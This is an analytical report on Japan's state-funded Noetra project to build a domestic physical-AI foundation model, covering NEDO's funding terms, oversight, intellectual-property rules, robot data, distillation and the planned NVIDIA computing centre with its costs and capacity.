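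METI gives the 387.3 billion yen to NEDO, which commissions Noetra and AIST to carry out research. Legally, the money is neither a subsidy nor an investment in Noetra's shares, although Jiji Press called it "aid" and Asia Times called it "subsidies".

NEDO is the customer for this project and pays the approved costs in full, including equipment, salaries and computing. It normally adds 10% for overheads. In most GENIAC rounds, the state instead subsidised half or two-thirds of the cost of a developer's own project. NEDO usually pays for researchers' time at standard rates, but it can cover the actual pay of people who earn more than the top of its scale. That should help Noetra recruit good AI engineers, who command high salaries.

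NEDO gives two reasons for covering the full cost. The first is that a competitive model needs more processors than any private company in Japan could easily afford. The second is that whether a market for such a model exists depends on events such as a foreign government extending its trade controls to users in Japan. Noetra may have few paying customers if American models stay available, but it could have a great many if they don't. Companies rarely invest on that basis, so the argument for public money is reasonable, though in making it NEDO concedes that the model may not pay for itself in normal times.

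The 387.3 billion yen is the project's budget for fiscal 2026. Noetra and AIST may get slightly less, because NEDO capped first-year requests at 383.4 billion. (A METI chart from April gives the budget as 378.3 billion, but two digits seem to be swapped.) The five-year figure of 1 trillion yen is even less certain, because NEDO asked bidders to propose their own provisional total and the government sets the budget each year. If the total comes to 1 trillion, about 610 billion will be left for the last four years, or roughly 150 billion a year.

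The first year's budget comes to nearly 3.9 billion yen for each of the roughly 100 engineers. Most of the money must therefore be for computing, even after subtracting AIST's share.

### Why green bonds pay for an AI model

The government is raising the money through its green transition bonds, according to The Next Web. The project is linked to carbon emissions because training and running large models uses a lot of electricity, and Japan imports most of its energy. NEDO argues that if Japanese companies build on foreign models, foreign developers decide how efficient those models are. Bidders therefore had to show that their work would help cut emissions in Japan.

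METI's evaluation plan for the NEDO project sets a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 60 million tonnes in 2035. Officials took Japan's 2023 emissions from industry, transport and buildings and applied the International Energy Agency's estimates of how much AI could save in each. The target therefore covers savings from all AI, including foreign software that adjusts office heating. METI says only that Noetra's model will contribute, and nobody could work out its share from these figures. In the short run the project will increase electricity use, because Noetra has to train the model before anyone can use it to save energy.

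### What happens if Noetra falls behind

METI plans to check progress every quarter and hold larger reviews, called stage gates, that decide the next year's plan and funding. Outside experts will test Noetra's released models and compare them with what developers elsewhere have achieved. They can then recommend changing the targets, and NEDO can raise or cut the budget, change the work or stop it. METI has promised to publish the results, except for confidential parts.

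The experts judge the project as a whole, so Noetra faces no automatic penalty for missing a target. In April METI had not yet set the most important target, the performance of the first model, and left it to the committee that would choose the winner. For later years, METI's governing board and NEDO's outside experts will revise the measures annually. Annual revision makes sense because tests in this field go out of date within months, but it also lets officials lower a target that Noetra is about to miss.

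Some of the other targets are easier to check:

- Noetra has to release at least one model a year.
- Researchers on the project should have 30 papers accepted by leading conferences in fiscal 2026. NEDO didn't expect to sign the contract until late August, which leaves about seven months, and conferences usually take several months to review a paper, so this looks unrealistic.
- By fiscal 2030, at least 80% of Japanese companies working on physical AI should use the model. METI counts only companies that already receive a certain amount of state support, and a company that merely trains its own AI on data from Noetra's model also qualifies. METI could come close to this target by making use of the model a condition of its subsidies.
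- METI also wants to count how much Noetra and AIST invest themselves, but in April it had set no minimum.

The first contract runs until the end of March 2028, and NEDO will then have to decide whether to renew it for three more years. By that time Noetra will have spent about a year building its computing centre, which is due to open in June 2028. The review in early 2028 is formally the most important one, but NEDO would find it very awkward to cancel the project three months before its main computer starts up.

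### Who owns the results

In many state-funded research projects in Japan, the company that does the work keeps its inventions under a law known as Japan's version of the American Bayh-Dole Act. NEDO decided not to apply this law to Noetra because it wants the model to serve as infrastructure for many businesses instead of giving one company a monopoly.

If a Noetra engineer invents a faster way to train the model, for example, Noetra applies for the patent in its own name, and NEDO covers the cost of the application. Once the patent is registered, Noetra must transfer it to NEDO free of charge. Noetra must also transfer software, databases and manuals, and any know-how that NEDO designates, free of charge.

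Noetra can then ask NEDO for a licence to use the invention, or for a "priority licence". A priority licence is exclusive, so NEDO won't license the invention to anyone new while it lasts. It normally runs for up to five years, and NEDO can extend it if the holder needs longer to recover an investment. Noetra can also propose that another company, such as one of its shareholders, receive the priority licence.

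This partly contradicts the aim of wide access. NEDO can refuse an exclusive licence if it gives its reasons, and can cancel one if the holder's plans no longer benefit the economy. Noetra must also make the finished models available to developers in Japan during the project, as NEDO confirmed after the selection. Exclusive licences are therefore more likely for particular tools and techniques than for the model itself. But a competitor that has to wait five years for access to a training method may no longer want it.

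### Two tracks with different rules

NEDO required every bid to cover both the development track and the exploratory track. It reasoned that AI changes too quickly for a few companies, or for Japan alone, to keep up.

AIST's exploratory track involves 13 research institutions, including the Institute of Science Tokyo, Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Nikkei report relayed by 凤凰网. The track's five themes include generating images and video and getting robots to work with people. AIST is supposed to pass the results on to Noetra.

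NEDO applies its ordinary terms to this track, so the researchers' institutions can keep their inventions. Universities would probably have been reluctant to join otherwise. But this could cause trouble if an important part of the model came from a foreign university, because NEDO would own Noetra's work on that part but not the original idea, and Noetra would need the university's permission to use it. How well this works depends on agreements between AIST and each institution.

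NEDO accepted one joint bid. MLex's *Japan launches advanced AI model project for physical AI* (2026) reported that NEDO had chosen two research teams, which makes the tracks sound like rivals. Both organisations contract with NEDO directly, partly because NEDO's rules don't normally allow a national research institute to pass NEDO funding on to a private company.

### How open was the competition?

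Any Japanese company or university with a research base in the country could bid, and NEDO held an online briefing. To accommodate new companies, NEDO accepted fewer than three years of accounts and let bidders show a clear prospect of having the right staff if they didn't have them yet. Bids earned extra marks if a smaller company or start-up had an important role as a direct contractor.

In practice, hardly anyone could have competed. Bidders had four weeks to plan a five-year project worth hundreds of billions of yen. NEDO accepted no partial bids, so each plan had to cover everything from language to robots and from basic research to release. Bidders also needed engineers who had built foundation models from scratch and run large numbers of processors. Only a few teams in Japan have that experience, and several were already joining Noetra. NTT might have been able to lead a rival bid,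 but there is no sign that it did.

NEDO named only the winner. It tells unsuccessful bidders privately and doesn't answer questions about the judging, so there may have been no other bids. The December report had also described a company led by SoftBank and a budget close to the final one three months before the competition opened. METI and the companies most likely worked out the general plan together and then put it through the usual procedure. That isn't necessarily improper, because METI wanted to bring Japan's developers together, and a contest between several smaller teams would have defeated that purpose. But it makes Noetra's win weak evidence that its plan was better than the alternatives.

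The judges did come from outside the project. NEDO listed six of them:

- Hitoshi Matsubara, dean of engineering at Kyoto Tachibana University, who chaired the committee
- Masashi Sugiyama, who heads an AI centre at the research institute RIKEN and teaches at the University of Tokyo
- Tadahiro Taniguchi, a professor at Kyoto University
- Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute and an executive at the insurer Sompo
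- Takuya Kudo, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey
- Atsushi Suzuki, an engineer at Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary

Noetra did not name any of their employers as an investor. It is a little strange that a Microsoft employee helped judge a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign AI, though Microsoft's engineers know what is needed to train and run large models.

### Is a consortium the right way to build a model?

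Tamba argues that Noetra was needed because Japan's AI developers were too scattered to compete. At the launch in July he said he wanted to unite them and offer the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to 蕃新聞's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Pooling processors helps in training a large model, because ten Japanese companies with a tenth of the processors each would produce ten weaker models and repeat much of each other's work.

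Asia Times was wary of what it called "another Japanese industry-bureaucracy combine", but somewhat reassured that Japan had other AI developers, such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. About two weeks later, Noetra announced that both had invested in it. They still develop and sell their own products, so Japan's AI development isn't all in one company, but they are less independent of the national project than they seemed in early July.

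The Next Web doubted that money and partners would be enough. It noted that Japan's earlier attempts at a national chatbot had never attracted many users, and that many national AI schemes had formed well-funded consortia but never produced a working product. It named none of these schemes, so it is hard to say how similar they were. The point about chatbots is fair, though, because several of the same companies were behind Japan's earlier language models.

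One advantage Noetra has over those efforts is that many of its likely customers are also its owners. Fanuc or Kajima can tell Noetra's engineers what a robot arm or a building site requires before the engineers build something unsuitable.

However, the owners also compete with one another. Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki sell industrial robots, and DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak sell machine tools. Each would benefit most if the others contributed their best data while it kept its own. Asia Times raised the problem of trade secrets but predicted that fear of Chinese competition would persuade companies to take part. That fear may well persuade them to invest, since a small stake is a cheap way to stay informed. But sharing data about how its best machines work is a much bigger step for a company, and buying shares doesn't show that it will do so.

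A consortium can also be slow to make decisions. NEDO evidently knew this, because it asked bidders to show who would make decisions and who would report to whom. Noetra responded by putting Okanohara in charge of the model, which is probably better than leaving it to a committee of shareholders.

### Engineers on loan

Noetra has built its research team mainly around engineers temporarily lent by the core firms, other investors, AIST and Preferred Networks. This let it begin full-scale research with people who had already trained models, within about three months of the first reports of its founding.

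However, engineers on loan usually expect to return to their employers, who choose which engineers to send and may prefer to keep their best. When the engineers return, they will take much of what they learned with them, which is good for Japanese industry in general but bad for a company that has to release a better model every year.

NEDO tried to reduce this risk in its bid criteria by seeking a team that could move people between jobs regardless of where they came from and take on outsiders after the project began. At the launch on 16 July, Akazawa said he would welcome more engineers from different backgrounds, according to GENIAC (2026). Neither Noetra nor METI appears to have published a headcount by early December 2026, so it is unclear how many have joined.

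Noetra also has to compete with its own partners for staff. Later in 2026, NEDO chose companies to develop robot models under a separate programme and listed them in *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／ロボット基盤モデルの研究開発（GENIAC）実施予定先一覧*. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions will develop a model for two-armed robots on production lines, KDDI one for robots in shops and warehouses, and Preferred Networks one for robots that move around indoors. These companies may eventually build on Noetra's model, but for now they need the same kind of engineers as Noetra.

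## The model Noetra is to build by 2030

Noetra plans to start with a text model, much like an ordinary language model, and work towards one that can predict what will happen in a physical scene. Robots will therefore probably get little direct use from its work before 2028.

### From text to the physical world

The founders' joint announcement of July 2026, which Honda published, describes three stages. In March, NEDO had set two targets with the same deadlines as the second and third stages.

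| Noetra's stage | When | What the model should do | NEDO's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | In phases from fiscal 2026 | Understand Japanese well, reason and follow instructions | – |
| Omni-modal model | By fiscal 2028 | Process text, images, video and sound together | By March 2029, reason about all of these and produce artificial training data for other developers |
| "Real-world Native AI" | Fiscal 2030 | Understand space and physical properties | By March 2031, reason about the physical world and serve as a base for companies' own physical AI |

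A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. An omni-modal model is a multimodal model that handles all types of data in a single system, so it can, for example, connect the words "not that one" with the tray a care worker is pointing at.

The last stage is the vaguest. In its project summary, NEDO describes an AI that can recognise, reproduce and predict the real world, but it commits the project only to contributing to such an AI.

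Noetra intends to work on a "generative" model alongside the reasoning one, according to GENIAC (2026). The work starts with image generation and is meant to end in a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. Noetra planned separate departments for language, omni-modal and world models, but wanted to hire and train people before assigning them.

The planned size is about a trillion parameters, though neither the joint announcement nor NEDO's basic plan includes a figure. NVIDIA (2026) expects Noetra's computing centre to support training on that scale as it expands. Some of the people involved have attempted training on that scale before. In a project that ended in fiscal 2024, a Preferred Networks subsidiary set out to test the early training of a trillion-parameter language model, according to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*. The project's main product was a model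 with 100 billion parameters.

Noetra's centre is due to open in June 2028, about ten months before NEDO's deadline for the second stage, so Noetra will have to do much of the development on other companies' computers.

Noetra does not appear to have released a model or published test results by early December 2026. Its first model is due in fiscal 2026, which ends on March 31, 2027. The Next Web instead gave the date as fiscal 2027 and wrote that the model was more than a year away, probably because the announcement refers to "the fiscal year ending March 31, 2027".

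Other companies already have models of the kind Noetra plans for 2028. NVIDIA announced on its blog that it had published Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open model that reasons about text, images, video and sound. In July the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT (2026) reported that its model for robots had come first in a test of understanding video with sound, with 85.2% of answers correct. Noetra's model may be larger and better at Japanese, but handling these four kinds of data will not make it unusual in 2028.

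It may be hard to tell how far behind the model is, since NEDO wrote in March that no established measure of multimodal ability existed. IDC (2026), a market research firm, suggests looking at what Noetra leaves out of its first model. IDC thinks the main danger is that Noetra, with 44 investors asking for different things, will fail to keep the model unified.

### How a language model can move an arm

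Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text but produces only text. Software cuts a camera image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, the same form the model uses for words. The model can then process the image together with a question and answer, for example, that the cup is to the left of the bowl.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements. Developers make one by training a VLM further on recordings of robots at work, each with the camera images, the instruction and what the arm did. The model outputs numbers, which might mean "move the hand 2 centimetres forward, tilt it 5 degrees, close the gripper". Some developers treat these numbers as extra words in the model's vocabulary. Others attach a second, smaller network that turns the VLM's internal results into a smooth series of movements.

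The Cabinet Secretariat also mentions vision-action models, which connect sight to movement more directly. It regards VLMs and VLAs as the leading approach for now but wants to allow for other designs.

A world model predicts what would happen next if a robot took a given action in the current scene, so the robot can compare several actions before it moves. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up and place objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. But the model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and a rival world model from NVIDIA took four minutes.

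That is too slow for most work near people. World models may be more useful at first for producing training data or for testing a robot model before it runs on a real machine.

### Clearing a tray in a care home

A care worker might tell a two-armed wheeled robot to clear a resident's lunch tray but leave the tea. The times below are typical for such a robot.

| Step | What does the work | Time available |
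|---|---|---|
| Record the scene | Cameras | About 33 milliseconds per image |
| Plan the task | VLM | One or two seconds |
| Produce the next half-second of movement | VLA | Under half a second |
| Adjust the motors | Ordinary control software | About 1 millisecond |
| Stop for a person | Separate safety system | Tens of milliseconds |

The VLM receives the spoken order and an image of the table. It has to identify the tea and break the job into steps, such as moving the cup onto the table, gripping the tray on both sides, lifting it and setting it on a trolley. A delay of a second or two does no harm at this stage because the arms are not moving.

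The VLA then uses the first step, the latest images and the position of each joint to produce perhaps 25 target positions for the hand, one for every 20 milliseconds. While the arm moves through these, the model has to prepare the next 25. If the model takes too long, the arm pauses or keeps moving based on old information.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives an idea of the response speed that is achievable. Its system took about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into a series of movements, and sent the robot 50 targets a second. In a quarter of a second, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 12.5 centimetres, far enough to knock over the tea if the resident has just moved it.

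Ordinary control software turns each target into joint angles and motor currents and corrects them about a thousand times a second. If the tray is heavier than it looked, the software increases the current. If the resident reaches out, a separate safety system has to stop the arm without waiting for the AI model.

After the robot sets the tray down, the VLM can check a new image to see whether the job is finished. If the image shows a napkin on the floor, the process would repeat.

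Noetra's model could help most with planning, and with teaching a smaller model to plan. The fast steps depend on robot data and good control engineering, so a better language model won't stop a gripper from slipping on a wet tray. A good world model might help if it could predict that tilting the tray by 10 degrees would spill the soup. Noetra hopes to have roughly this kind of model by 2030.

### From a trillion parameters to a few billion

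At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, far more than a robot's onboard computer has. A robot also can't always count on a connection to a data centre. The government's strategy therefore relies on distillation.

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next word. In distillation, developers train a small model to match a large model's whole list instead of only the correct answer. The list contains more information. It might show that "bowl" was nearly as likely as "cup", while "chair" was very unlikely.

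Preferred Networks, whose engineers are now on loan to Noetra, has made a smaller language model from a larger one in a state-funded project. According to NEDO's summary, the company trained a model with 31 billion parameters and removed the less useful parts until 8 billion remained. It then retrained the smaller model with the larger one as its teacher. This made the small model more accurate than the company's other methods had.

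Google DeepMind used a similar approach for Gemini Robotics. Its main part is a smaller model distilled from a larger one for reasoning about physical scenes. But this smaller model runs in a data centre, and only the last part of the system, which produces the movements, runs on the robot.

Distillation can give a smaller model only the abilities the large model has. If Noetra's model has learned from text and video but never from recordings of a robot's joint movements, a smaller copy will be able to recognise a tray but not lift one. Developers would still have to train the copy on robot recordings.

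A domestic teacher model has one clear advantage, since leading American AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing ones. Noetra's model is meant to help train other models, and NEDO wants it to produce artificial training data for Japanese companies by March 2029.

### The AI Robot Association's open model

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) is instead starting with robot data. The test version of its robot foundation model, due around June 2027, will be open source, and the Cabinet Secretariat wants a version based on Noetra's model to follow as early as possible.

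Noetra's first model is mainly for language, and a VLA needs vision, so AIRoA's test version will presumably use another developer's VLM. That could be a foreign open model or a small Japanese one. The National Institute of Informatics, for example, has released a test version of a 9-billion-parameter VLM, according to its project summary.

AIRoA's researchers described the first part of their collection in *AIRoA MoMa Dataset* (2025). That part contained 25,469 recordings from a wheeled Toyota robot with one arm, averaging about 13 seconds each and totaling about 94 hours. The recordings include camera images, joint positions and the forces at the robot's wrist, with labels for both the overall goal and the individual movements. The force readings are valuable because many collections have only video and positions, and a camera can't show how hard a gripper is pressing.

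AIST's work should also help. Its researchers began a project in fiscal 2024 on foundation models for images, sound and three-dimensional measurements, according to AIST slides. Under Noetra's project, they are now developing a "collaborative" VLA for robots that share a task with people. They also plan to study how one model can learn from robots with different bodies, which AIRoA will need to combine recordings from many manufacturers' robots.

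### GENIAC's awards of 14 May

METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes related to Making Manufacturing and Other Data* (2026) describes two kinds of award that GENIAC made in May 2026. Nine projects will find ways to prepare factory and other data for AI, test them on real data and publish what they learn. METI pays for each of these as a year of commissioned research.

The other two projects will receive grants for up to three years to develop robot foundation models. METI opened this category for models that directly control self-driving vehicles on public roads, drones and autonomous ships. None of these machines count towards the 10 million robots. Grants for two-armed factory robots and shop robots came later in the year, with the awards to SB Intuitions, KDDI and Preferred Networks.

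The nine data projects may therefore matter more to Noetra. On 17 July, 22 companies from GENIAC's data programmes met Noetra's engineers at a workshop, where METI's Toshikazu Okuya outlined a plan to jointly build datasets on friction and touch.

### How much robot data there is

Robot models have no training data comparable to what the internet provided for language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He doubts that video, simulation or people operating robots remotely will close the gap soon. He wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots useful now, so that they collect data while they work. His proposal is very close to the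 Japanese government's plan.

The largest private collections are growing fast, however. The American start-up Generalist AI reported in *GEN-0* (2025) that it had 270,000 hours of real handling data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, it would match AIRoA's 94 hours in about an hour and a half. AIRoA's collection has presumably grown a good deal since 2025, but it would have to grow enormously to catch up. Generalist AI also found that its models improved predictably with more data, as language models do, which favours whoever has the most data.

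Other results are more encouraging for Japan. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and varied the number of places, objects and repetitions. Adding new places and objects helped far more than repeating demonstrations in the same setting. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed at two simple tasks about 90% of the time in places it had never been.

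Physical Intelligence, another American company, reported something similar for housework in *π0.5* (2025). The model's training data included only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Most of the data came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. The model could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom in homes that were not in its training data, though it still made mistakes.

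If variety matters most, one hour of recording from each of a thousand care homes could be more useful than a thousand hours from one. Japan could organise this, and AIRoA or the government may be better placed to do so than a single robot maker.

### What the factories hold

Conventional factory robots repeat the same path every time, so the millionth recording of a welding arm adds almost nothing to the first thousand. Much of the factory data that ministers describe as Japan's advantage is therefore probably of little use for teaching a robot to cope with surprises.

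It may be more useful for other tasks, such as predicting breakdowns from records of vibration and motor current, or using inspection images to teach a model what a bad weld looks like. Records of workers stepping in to correct a machine are especially valuable. Video of skilled workers could also help, although it doesn't record how hard their fingers press.

Turning recordings into training data is slow as well. Turing, a Japanese self-driving car company, recorded more than 3,500 hours of driving in Tokyo with state support, according to NEDO. It turned about 3% of this, just over 100 hours, into data that links camera footage with descriptions and driving actions.

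### Sharing without giving away secrets

Noetra's investors expect to gain from each other's data. OMRON (2026), which makes sensors and factory controls, said it was joining to strengthen industrial AI "by integrating field data". In *Investment in Noetra Corp. to Support the Development of a Japan-Developed Multimodal* (2026), the robot maker FANUC called the model a core technology for AI robots. At the launch event on 16 July, METI also introduced companies that will supply training data (GENIAC, 2026).

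But some of the companies are rivals, and Fanuc's recordings of difficult assembly jobs would improve the model for Yaskawa too. A model can also memorise parts of its training data, so a user might be able to extract details of a customer's production line.

The simplest way for a company to protect its secrets is to download Noetra's weights (the values of the model's parameters) and continue training on its own computers. Taiwan's 蕃新聞 describes this kind of arrangement, in which companies use factory data in a closed environment within Japan. The drawback is that the shared model doesn't gain the resulting improvements.

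Companies could instead train copies of a model at their own sites and send back only the changes to its parameters, a method called federated learning. This is harder with a very large model, and the changes can still reveal something about the data. A company could also describe the kinds of failure it sees and have a model generate similar, artificial examples that don't match any real customer.

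METI's plan for friction and touch data avoids much of the conflict. A steel part slides on a rubber grip in much the same way in a Fanuc factory as in a Yaskawa one, and neither company loses much by sharing that data. The same is true of data on lifts, doors and shop shelves. To get data on the most valuable factory processes, Noetra will probably have to pay companies or offer them something that the others don't get.

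### Why simulation doesn't solve it

A simulated robot can practise continuously without breaking anything. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes an open robot model that NVIDIA trained partly on simulated data. The company generated 780,000 sequences of movement, equal to about 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, in 11 hours. It found that adding them to the real data improved the model's performance by 40%.

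Skills that a robot learns in simulation can fail in the real world, a problem the strategy calls the "Sim2Real gap". To simulate lifting a lunch tray, the software needs to calculate how the plastic bends, the bowls slide and the soup moves. If the simulated tray is slightly less slippery than the real one, a robot can learn a grip that works every time in the simulation and then drop the real tray.

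Developers often randomly vary the friction, weight and lighting in simulation, so that the real tray falls within the range covered in training. This has worked well for walking, where most contact is between feet and floor, but it works less well for hands, which touch soft and slippery things at many points at once. Better measurements of friction and touch would also improve the simulations.

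### Who may use the weights

Noetra must make models available in Japan during the project, along with their trained weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run, adapt or distil the models without having Noetra process their data.

NVIDIA calls the planned models "open", but in the same announcement it limits the weights to domestic developers and enterprises. Most people in AI use the term for models that anyone in the world can download. For instance, the National Institute of Informatics released its LLM-jp-4 language models in fiscal 2025 under a licence that allows commercial use anywhere. It also published the training text and the training recipe.

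NEDO describes Noetra's system as "managed" publication with guaranteed transparency and public benefit. 蕃新聞 links it to Japan's revised foreign exchange and trade law, which restricts exports of sensitive technology. The published plans don't define who counts as Japanese. It is unclear whether a Japanese carmaker could use the model in an American factory, or whether the Tokyo office of a foreign company could download it.

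There are good reasons for a limit. Japanese taxpayers are paying for the model, and a Chinese robot maker could otherwise use it to compete with Japanese ones. Companies may also be more willing to contribute data if foreign rivals can't download the result.

Limiting access to the model means fewer people will test and improve it. Researchers abroad often find faults in open models and build tools for the ones they use. The limit will also be hard to enforce once hundreds of companies have the file, since one leak would defeat it.

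The restriction may also conflict with AIRoA's plans. If AIRoA distils Noetra's model into a robot model and publishes that as open source, foreign companies will get part of the restricted model's ability. The government would have to accept this, restrict the robot model too, or keep the robot model separate from Noetra's.

### From scratch or from someone else's model

NEDO is paying for both approaches. In one GENIAC project, the Japanese company Asilla is adapting Qwen3.5, an open model from China's Alibaba, to interpret security camera footage. According to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*, Asilla has 8 million video recordings of unusual events and is turning them into about 1.5 million questions and answers. A version with 4 billion parameters will run on local computers and one with 27 billion in the cloud.

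This is a sensible use of a small company's money because it lets Asilla concentrate on data that few others have. But Japanese security guards may come to depend on Alibaba for the next version.

The National Institute of Informatics trained its LLM-jp-4 models from scratch on a modest scale, using about 11.7 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The model with 8 billion parameters scored 7.54 out of 10 on a test of Japanese conversation, compared with 7.14 for a model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. The two were about equal on a broader set of Japanese tests. So a Japanese team can match a foreign model of that size, but the gain in quality was small, and Alibaba has since released newer models.

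The main reasons to start from scratch are therefore control and experience. The developer can choose the training data and a design that suits robots. The Cabinet Secretariat also wants Japan to gain practical knowledge of large-scale training, much of which engineers learn only by doing it. Japan would keep that knowledge even if Noetra's first models were mediocre. Gaining it is a more convincing reason than the hope of beating American models, especially since Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI, said at the launch that Japan still had trouble competing with the best.

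Sakana AI, one of Noetra's investors, became known for combining other developers' models but is now building its own from scratch to control the data and methods, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release*. The first version, a smaller model that customers can run on their own computers, is due in 2027, so some Japanese companies may be choosing between it and Noetra's model within a year.

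Robot developers don't have to wait for either. They can train a VLA on a foreign open model now, keep their recordings, and reuse them with Noetra's model if it is good enough. Changing the base model would require new training and safety tests, but not new recordings, which take the longest to replace.

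## July 2026: the Nvidia computing centre and the meaning of sovereignty

Noetra plans to train its largest models in a new computing centre with about 27,500 Rubin processors from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. The two companies announced the centre on 16 July 2026. Construction is due to start in April 2027, and the centre is due to open in June 2028 with 140 megawatts of capacity.

NVIDIA will supply most of what goes inside the centre: the Rubin graphics processors (GPUs) for the heavy calculation, 13,750 ordinary processors to manage them, the racks, the network and much of the software. It called the centre the world's first national AI infrastructure for physical AI. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* noted that this claim is NVIDIA's own. Nine days later, NVIDIA (2026) announced an expansion of South Korea's national AI infrastructure.

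### Where it will be and who will run it

Neither company named a site. The Chinese report that places the centre in Sakai, near Osaka, is plausible, because SoftBank bought a former Sharp television-panel factory there for a data centre. Reusing much of that building would also help to explain the fourteen-month schedule, which is very short for building a centre of this size on empty land.

It is also unclear who will run the machines day to day. NVIDIA's announcement describes the centre as Noetra's, but in the joint announcement that Honda published, SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, promised to provide Noetra with AI infrastructure. SoftBank, one of Noetra's owners, could therefore also become the centre's landlord or operator.

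Until 2028, Noetra will use computers run by providers based in Japan. It hasn't named them, but SoftBank is the obvious candidate. In December 2025, SoftBank started up a system of NVIDIA GB200 processors, partly to develop its own Sarashina language models (SoftBank, 2025). It then announced a cloud service for AI developers, due to open in October 2026 (SoftBank, 2026).

### Does it fit within 1 trillion yen?

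Noetra and NVIDIA did not publish a price. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* calculated that the processors would fill 382 racks of 72 processors each, and reported that suppliers were quoting $5 million to $7 million a rack. At those prices, the racks alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion.

The building is harder to price. One guide is a centre that NTT Data may build in Osaka for the American AI company Anthropic. AiSeek's *NTT Plans Up to 1 Trillion Yen Osaka Hub* (2026), a machine-written summary of a Nikkei Asia report, puts the construction cost at up to 1 trillion yen for up to 500 megawatts, excluding most of the computers. That is about 2 billion yen per megawatt.

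| Cost | Billion yen | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 300–420 | Quoted prices, 158.5 yen to the dollar |
| Building | 280 | Same cost per megawatt as the Osaka plan |
| Electricity to March 2031 | 70 | Full power, 20 yen per kilowatt-hour |
| Total | 650–770 | |

The centre probably fits within the 1 trillion yen, but it would use most of the money, leaving about 230 to 350 billion yen for rented computers, salaries and AIST's research over five years. Reusing a factory would make the building cheaper, and SoftBank might pay for it and charge rent. The state could also pay directly, since NEDO's eligible costs for the project include building work.

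The timing of the payments is more of a problem. After the first year, the project may get only about 150 billion yen a year. The racks and building would cost roughly 580 to 700 billion yen, most of it to be spent before the summer of 2028. Noetra would therefore have to commit much of the first year's money to the centre in advance, or the government would have to bring later payments forward.

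IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) also suggests that the first-year money is mainly for infrastructure. IDC calculates that this payment equals more than half of all spending on AI infrastructure in Japan in 2025.

### What 27,500 processors can do

Dividing 140 megawatts by 27,500 gives about 5 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the cooling, the network and everything else.

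A rough estimate of the centre's yearly training capacity needs three assumptions:

- At its peak, each processor performs 17.5 quadrillion operations (simple sums) a second at the low, 8-bit precision that developers often use for training.
- The centre averages a third of that peak, because processors wait for data and for each other, and some are always out of order.
- It runs all year and only trains models.

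The result is about 5 × 10²⁷ operations a year. This is consistent with IDC's figure of at least 30 times the peak performance of ABCI 3.0, AIST's current machine.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. The new centre could do that in about nine days. The 4,000 or so Blackwell processors that SoftBank had installed by July 2025 would need more than seven months.

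Both times would be shorter for a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large ones do. But besides the final training run, engineers have to try out many designs, train on video, and generate artificial data for other developers.

### Ten months before the deadline

The ten months between the centre's opening and the deadline for Noetra's omni-modal model would be enough for several large training runs if the processors worked together reliably from the start, but engineers often need months to get thousands of new processors to do so. NVIDIA also expects the centre to expand over time, which suggests that Noetra will install the processors in stages.

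A six-month delay would leave Noetra with four months, so it will probably have to train a complete version on rented computers first, then use the new centre to improve it. The centre will matter more for the final model, due in fiscal 2030.

The processors will no longer be new, either. By August 2026 the American cloud company CoreWeave was running Rubin racks. According to NVIDIA, CoreWeave got ten times as much output per megawatt from them as from the previous generation in a test with one language model. NVIDIA chose that test, so the usual gain is probably smaller. But if NVIDIA keeps improving its processors at anything like this rate, developers who buy in 2028 will get much more output from the same electricity.

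### How large it is by world standards

The centre will be very large for Japan, but companies elsewhere are building bigger ones.

| Site | Main user | Capacity | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra | Noetra | 140 MW | June 2028 |
| Sejong, South Korea | Naver's cloud customers | 55 MW, growing to 200 MW | By 2028 |
| Narvik, Norway | Microsoft | 230 MW | 2027 |
| Osaka (under discussion) | Anthropic | Up to 500 MW | Partly from 2028 |
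| PORTS-Pike, United States | OpenAI | About 4,250 MW | 2028 to 2030 |

Microsoft is due to receive more than 30,000 Rubin processors in Narvik, one year before Noetra receives its 27,500, according to Converge Digest. The planned OpenAI site is about 30 times the size of Noetra's. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12,000 megawatts of NVIDIA computing, according to NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*.

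These are mostly plans for 2027 and later. For 2026, American companies had planned several sites of about 1,000 megawatts each, seven times Noetra's capacity. Chinese companies publish few comparable figures.

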